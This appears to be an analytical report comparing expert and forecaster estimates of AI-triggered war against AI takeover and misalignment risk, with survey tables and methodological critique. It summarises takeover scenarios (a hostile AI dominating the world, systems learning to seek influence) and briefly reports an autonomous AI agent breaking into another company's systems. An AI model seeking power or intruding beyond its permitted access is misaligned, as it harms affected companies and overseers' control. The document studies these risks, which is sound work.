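Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence by accident during training, and humanity goes extinct or loses all control once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
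- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
- Someone misuses AI in some other way.

A sixth option covered everything else. The war scenario applied only if the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI, and if people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause. This is close to the definition of AI-triggered war used here, but it excludes wars that automated systems start by themselves.

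| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five scenarios, including war | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

Clarke and colleagues published these ranges but no separate figure for war. They asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the averages needn't add up to 100 percent. The six averages total between 100 and 115 percent. Scaling them down to 100 would put war's share at about 13 to 17 percent.

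The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI, a combined probability of 50 percent, four or five times the median for war. But the third scenario describes a gradual loss of influence, which might not count as a takeover. On average, respondents considered war about as likely as either of the first two scenarios.

Respondents disagreed widely around these averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about the odds on a fair die).

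Clarke and colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. One problem is that the scenarios overlap. Clarke advised a reader against using the results to estimate the value of different kinds of research, partly because better cooperation would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was also so broad that it included a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented if built in time, and some respondents may not have realized this.

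### Later surveys

More recent surveys have asked about related risks without asking about war separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. They defined a catastrophe as, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

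| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

A great-power war could belong in the first row, but so could a terrorist attack or a piece of malware that caused $100 billion in damage and killed nobody. "Competitive dynamics" means racing that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, which can cause several kinds of catastrophe. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group of experts rated each row. Still, the study suggests that experts looking five years ahead don't consider misalignment clearly more dangerous than people using AI as a weapon.

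In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put a similar question to 241 AI models, asking for the most likely main cause of an AI catastrophe. Loss of control was named in 88 percent of answers and an AI race in 10 percent. The race category included automated warfare, but also companies that put profit ahead of safety. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, they mostly show how much more people have written about loss of control than about an AI race.

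### How likely a great-power war is

Forecasts of war are easier to find, though few isolate the effect of AI. In *How likely is World War III?*, Stephen Clare, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours study, estimated the chance of a great-power war this century at about 45 percent. He gave a 10 percent chance of a war at least as bad as World War II and a 1 percent chance of one that causes extinction. He started from the historical rate of great-power wars and lowered it because they may have become less common since 1945.

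All three numbers come from one person and cover the same period, so comparing them makes some sense. They imply that between a fifth and a quarter of great-power wars would be at least as bad as World War II, and that about one in 45 would cause extinction.

The later 80,000 Hours study gives a range of 0.05 to 2 percent for an existential catastrophe that war causes directly. The bottom of the range comes from adding up the risks from each type of weapon. The study puts the existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next century at 0.01 percent and attributes half of this, as a guess, to major conflicts. It then assumes that biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war each contribute the same 0.005 percent, for a total of 0.025 percent, so AI's one-fifth share is an assumption.

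The top of the range is based on Braumoeller's statistics on past wars, which imply about a 1.5 percent chance of extinction if there are 50 more wars in the next 100 years. Clare thought this was too high and set the top at 1 percent. He then doubled both ends of the range to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently damage their future. The top is 40 times the bottom, a reasonable spread given how little anyone knows.

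*Can a war cause human extinction?* reports that Aaron Clauset, in 2018 research on past wars, estimated a 50 percent chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about a 4 percent chance over 77 years. Clauset did not estimate the chance of extinction.

Forecasts of ordinary great-power war are less speculative. In March 2023, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20 percent chance of a third world war before 2050, defined as one that kills more than 10 million people and involves a large part of the world's population or economy. That June, a combined forecast put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17 percent. Both forecasts are now more than three years old. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), a survey of geostrategists and foresight experts from the fall of 2025, 40 percent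 of respondents expected another world war within ten years. That share isn't an estimate of the probability, because if every respondent thought the chance was 40 percent, all of them would answer no to a yes-or-no question.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's figures

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about AI and nuclear war in separate studies. Its newest results, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

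| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert attributed 67 percent of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30 percent if it was slow.

These figures don't show how much of AI's share comes from war, and forecasters may have disagreed about whether to include it. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. They would presumably count most future great-power wars as AI-related. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI.

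The institute asked a more relevant question about smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. But these answers may be a poor guide to what would cause a disaster that kills 800 million people.

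In its earlier study, the institute asked how likely it was that a nuclear war would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, said 1 percent.

The same study asked how particular events would change the risk. According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If the overall risk is 5 percent and an invasion would raise it to 10, then the risk without an invasion is:

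(5 − 0.25 × 10) ÷ 0.75 = 3.3 percent

Ruling out an invasion would therefore remove about a third of the risk, though this figure is approximate because it combines the medians of several questions. The institute could use the same method for AI by asking nuclear experts for the risk of war under slow and under rapid AI progress. The difference would be an estimate of how much risk rapid progress adds.

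### Why one source's number can't be divided by another's

Many estimates are available, but dividing one source's figure for war by another source's figure for AI can produce almost any value for war's share.

| Figure for war | Figure for AI | "Share" |
|---|---|---|
| Clare: a war at least as bad as World War II, this century, 10% | Forecasting Research Institute: over a tenth of humanity killed by 2100, rapid progress, 10% | 100% |
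| Nuclear experts: 10 million deaths by 2045, 5% | The same | 50% |
| 80,000 Hours: existential catastrophe in the next century, at least 0.05% | Ord: existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next century, 10% | 0.5% |

In the first two rows, the war could be far smaller than the AI catastrophe. World War II killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and 10 million deaths would be just over 0.1 percent today. The second row also compares a period that ends in 2045 with one that ends in 2100. The last row uses similar periods and definitions, but like the others, it includes wars that have nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for AI may also already include AI-triggered wars.

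Even if two estimates measure comparable things, they may come from people with very different views. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2.5 percent. But superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI was roughly a tenth of the specialists', so using superforecasters' estimates for both risks would make the result about ten times as large.

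The institute avoided this problem in 2026 by calculating each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk and then taking the median of those ratios. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three experts put the risk from AI-triggered war at 0.1, 1 and 3 percent, and the total risk from AI at 1, 20 and 4 percent. Dividing the median war risk of 1 percent by the median total of 4 percent suggests that war's share is 25 percent. But the experts' own shares are 10, 5 and 75 percent, so the median share is 10 percent.

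### Tool or agent

Security analysts and alignment researchers often mean different things by AI. Security analysts usually mean something a state owns and uses, like a missile or a satellite, while alignment researchers worry that AI will act on goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues write that scholars of international relations have overwhelmingly studied "narrow" AI, which works only in particular domains. Such a system can mislead a general or help find a submarine, but it is unlikely to take over the world.

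Fearon, who doubts that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence, uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence. He therefore considers very powerful systems, but mainly as tools. He works from a list of five national security problems that AGI might create. One is the emergence of artificial entities with their own agency, but he says he has no "considered views" on it. Even if he is right that AI won't make great-power war much more attractive, his argument may have no bearing on the risk of AI takeover.

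The collection in which Fearon's paper appears has a similar gap. Its editors explain that "stability" in these papers generally refers to conflict between states. Under that definition, an AI that seized power without starting a war would hardly count as a threat to stability. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of an AI race that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete."

Alignment researchers have the opposite blind spot. Listing the ways an AI could misbehave doesn't explain why two governments would fail to reach a bargain, or what a frightened leader would do in a crisis. Someone who treats war mostly as background to the race for superintelligence may also overlook that far weaker AI could start a war.

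### Different periods and different losses

Security analysts and alignment researchers also tend to use different time horizons. The Atlantic Council asked about the next ten years and the nuclear study about the next two decades, while people who study existential risk often consider a century or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, AI catastrophe has a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if progress is slow and a 10 percent chance by 2100 if it is rapid. Two people could accept both estimates and still disagree by a factor of 125 about how dangerous AI is, if one expects slow progress and plans only to 2030 while the other expects rapid progress and looks ahead to 2100.

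This part of the disagreement may shrink. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, which puts it inside the period that military planners already consider.

Differences over what to count may last longer. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would count in full in the nuclear study but almost certainly not at all in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, since humanity would recover. A defense official's job is to protect people alive today, which is a good reason to use the first measure. Many alignment researchers use the second because they entered the field out of concern for humanity's long-run future.

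### Precedent and its absence

Security analysts can start from the past rate of great-power wars, as Clare did. People agree on that starting point, though they can argue about how far to adjust the rate.

No AI takeover has ever happened, so alignment researchers have no precedent to start from. They have to reason from how engineers train AI systems and how those systems behave in tests. This can look like speculation to someone used to working from precedent, but precedent can mislead too, since most past wars involved much weaker weapons.

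*Can a war cause human extinction?* argues that people who don't understand how an event would come about tend to give it a probability between 1 and 99 percent, since that range covers nearly everything they deal with in daily life. But the true probability could be one in a million or one in a billion. A 1 percent guess from either group, whether about an extinction-level war or a takeover, could therefore be a huge overestimate even if it feels cautious.

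Unfamiliarity with the arguments also seems to contribute to the disagreement. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. If many AI experts don't know the arguments about takeover, most specialists in nuclear strategy probably don't either.

### How large the professional divide is

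*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the full results of the 2020 survey, reports that respondents who worked on policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while those who worked on technical problems were slightly more concerned about misalignment. The difference looked like roughly 15 percent against 10. This was small compared with the disagreement among individuals, so even within AI safety, a person's job was a poor guide to their opinion. The tendency may exist because people choose a profession that studies a danger they already worry about, or because they come to worry about it by studying it every day.

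The post also reports that the median respondent gave about a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. If a tenth to a fifth of that risk came from war, these researchers put the existential risk from AI-triggered war at very roughly 1 to 2 percent, near the top of the range that 80,000 Hours gives for wars of every kind. Multiplying averages like this is crude, but it suggests that people in AI safety ranked war lower because they thought takeover was even more dangerous, not because they thought war was safe.

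People also do not always work on the risk they fear most. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as doing the same for a specific risk such as a biotechnology disaster. It also estimates that about 13,000 people in American government, think tanks and universities work on preventing such a war, compared with an earlier count of 400 who worked on existential risks from AI. The AI figure must be much higher by now. Still, someone could think war is the larger danger and choose alignment research because an extra person would accomplish more there.

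Several people's work spans both fields. Rendall, a scholar of international relations, wrote his paper on the AI race with two philosophers who study AI risk. Jim Mitre of RAND thinks AI probably won't cause the next big war, but he also helped write the list of national security problems that includes artificial entities with their own agency. Brundage comes from AI policy and warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if a rival seemed close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, lists great-power war as one of four routes to catastrophe, along with loss of control, misuse and permanent authoritarian rule.

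Concern about AI catastrophe has also spread among national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of 111 practitioners, found urgent concern about both catastrophic risks from AI and its integration with nuclear weapons. It is becoming less accurate to say that security analysts and alignment researchers ignore each other's subject.

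### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Evidence can help most with the question of how fast AI is advancing. By 2030, it should be fairly clear whether the institute's slow or rapid scenario was closer to the truth, and people who accept its conditional forecasts should then revise their estimates in the same direction. Better tests could show whether advanced systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intended. Military exercises could show how well AI tracks submarines, although governments would probably keep the results secret.

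Real incidents may also change minds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that its survey of security practitioners ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026, ending just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which an autonomous AI agent broke into another company's systems. Repeating the survey would show whether the incident made practitioners more worried about losing control of AI.

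Past accuracy is less helpful in deciding whom to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament against what had happened by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI differ about tenfold, so at least one group must be badly wrong about the long run, but the short-run results don't show which.

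Waiting won't necessarily settle the question either. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that outcome will be compatible with both the experts' estimate of 5 percent and the superforecasters' estimate of 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible should then lower the probability that the experts were right from 50 percent to about 49 percent. A catastrophe would raise it to 83 percent.

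Evidence can't settle whether to count deaths or the permanent loss of humanity's future, or how to divide a catastrophe between two causes. A survey could keep these choices from distorting the comparison by asking security analysts and alignment researchers about the same period, death toll and definition of an AI-triggered war, with separate questions about deaths and permanent loss. Any remaining difference between the groups would then be a disagreement about how likely these events are.
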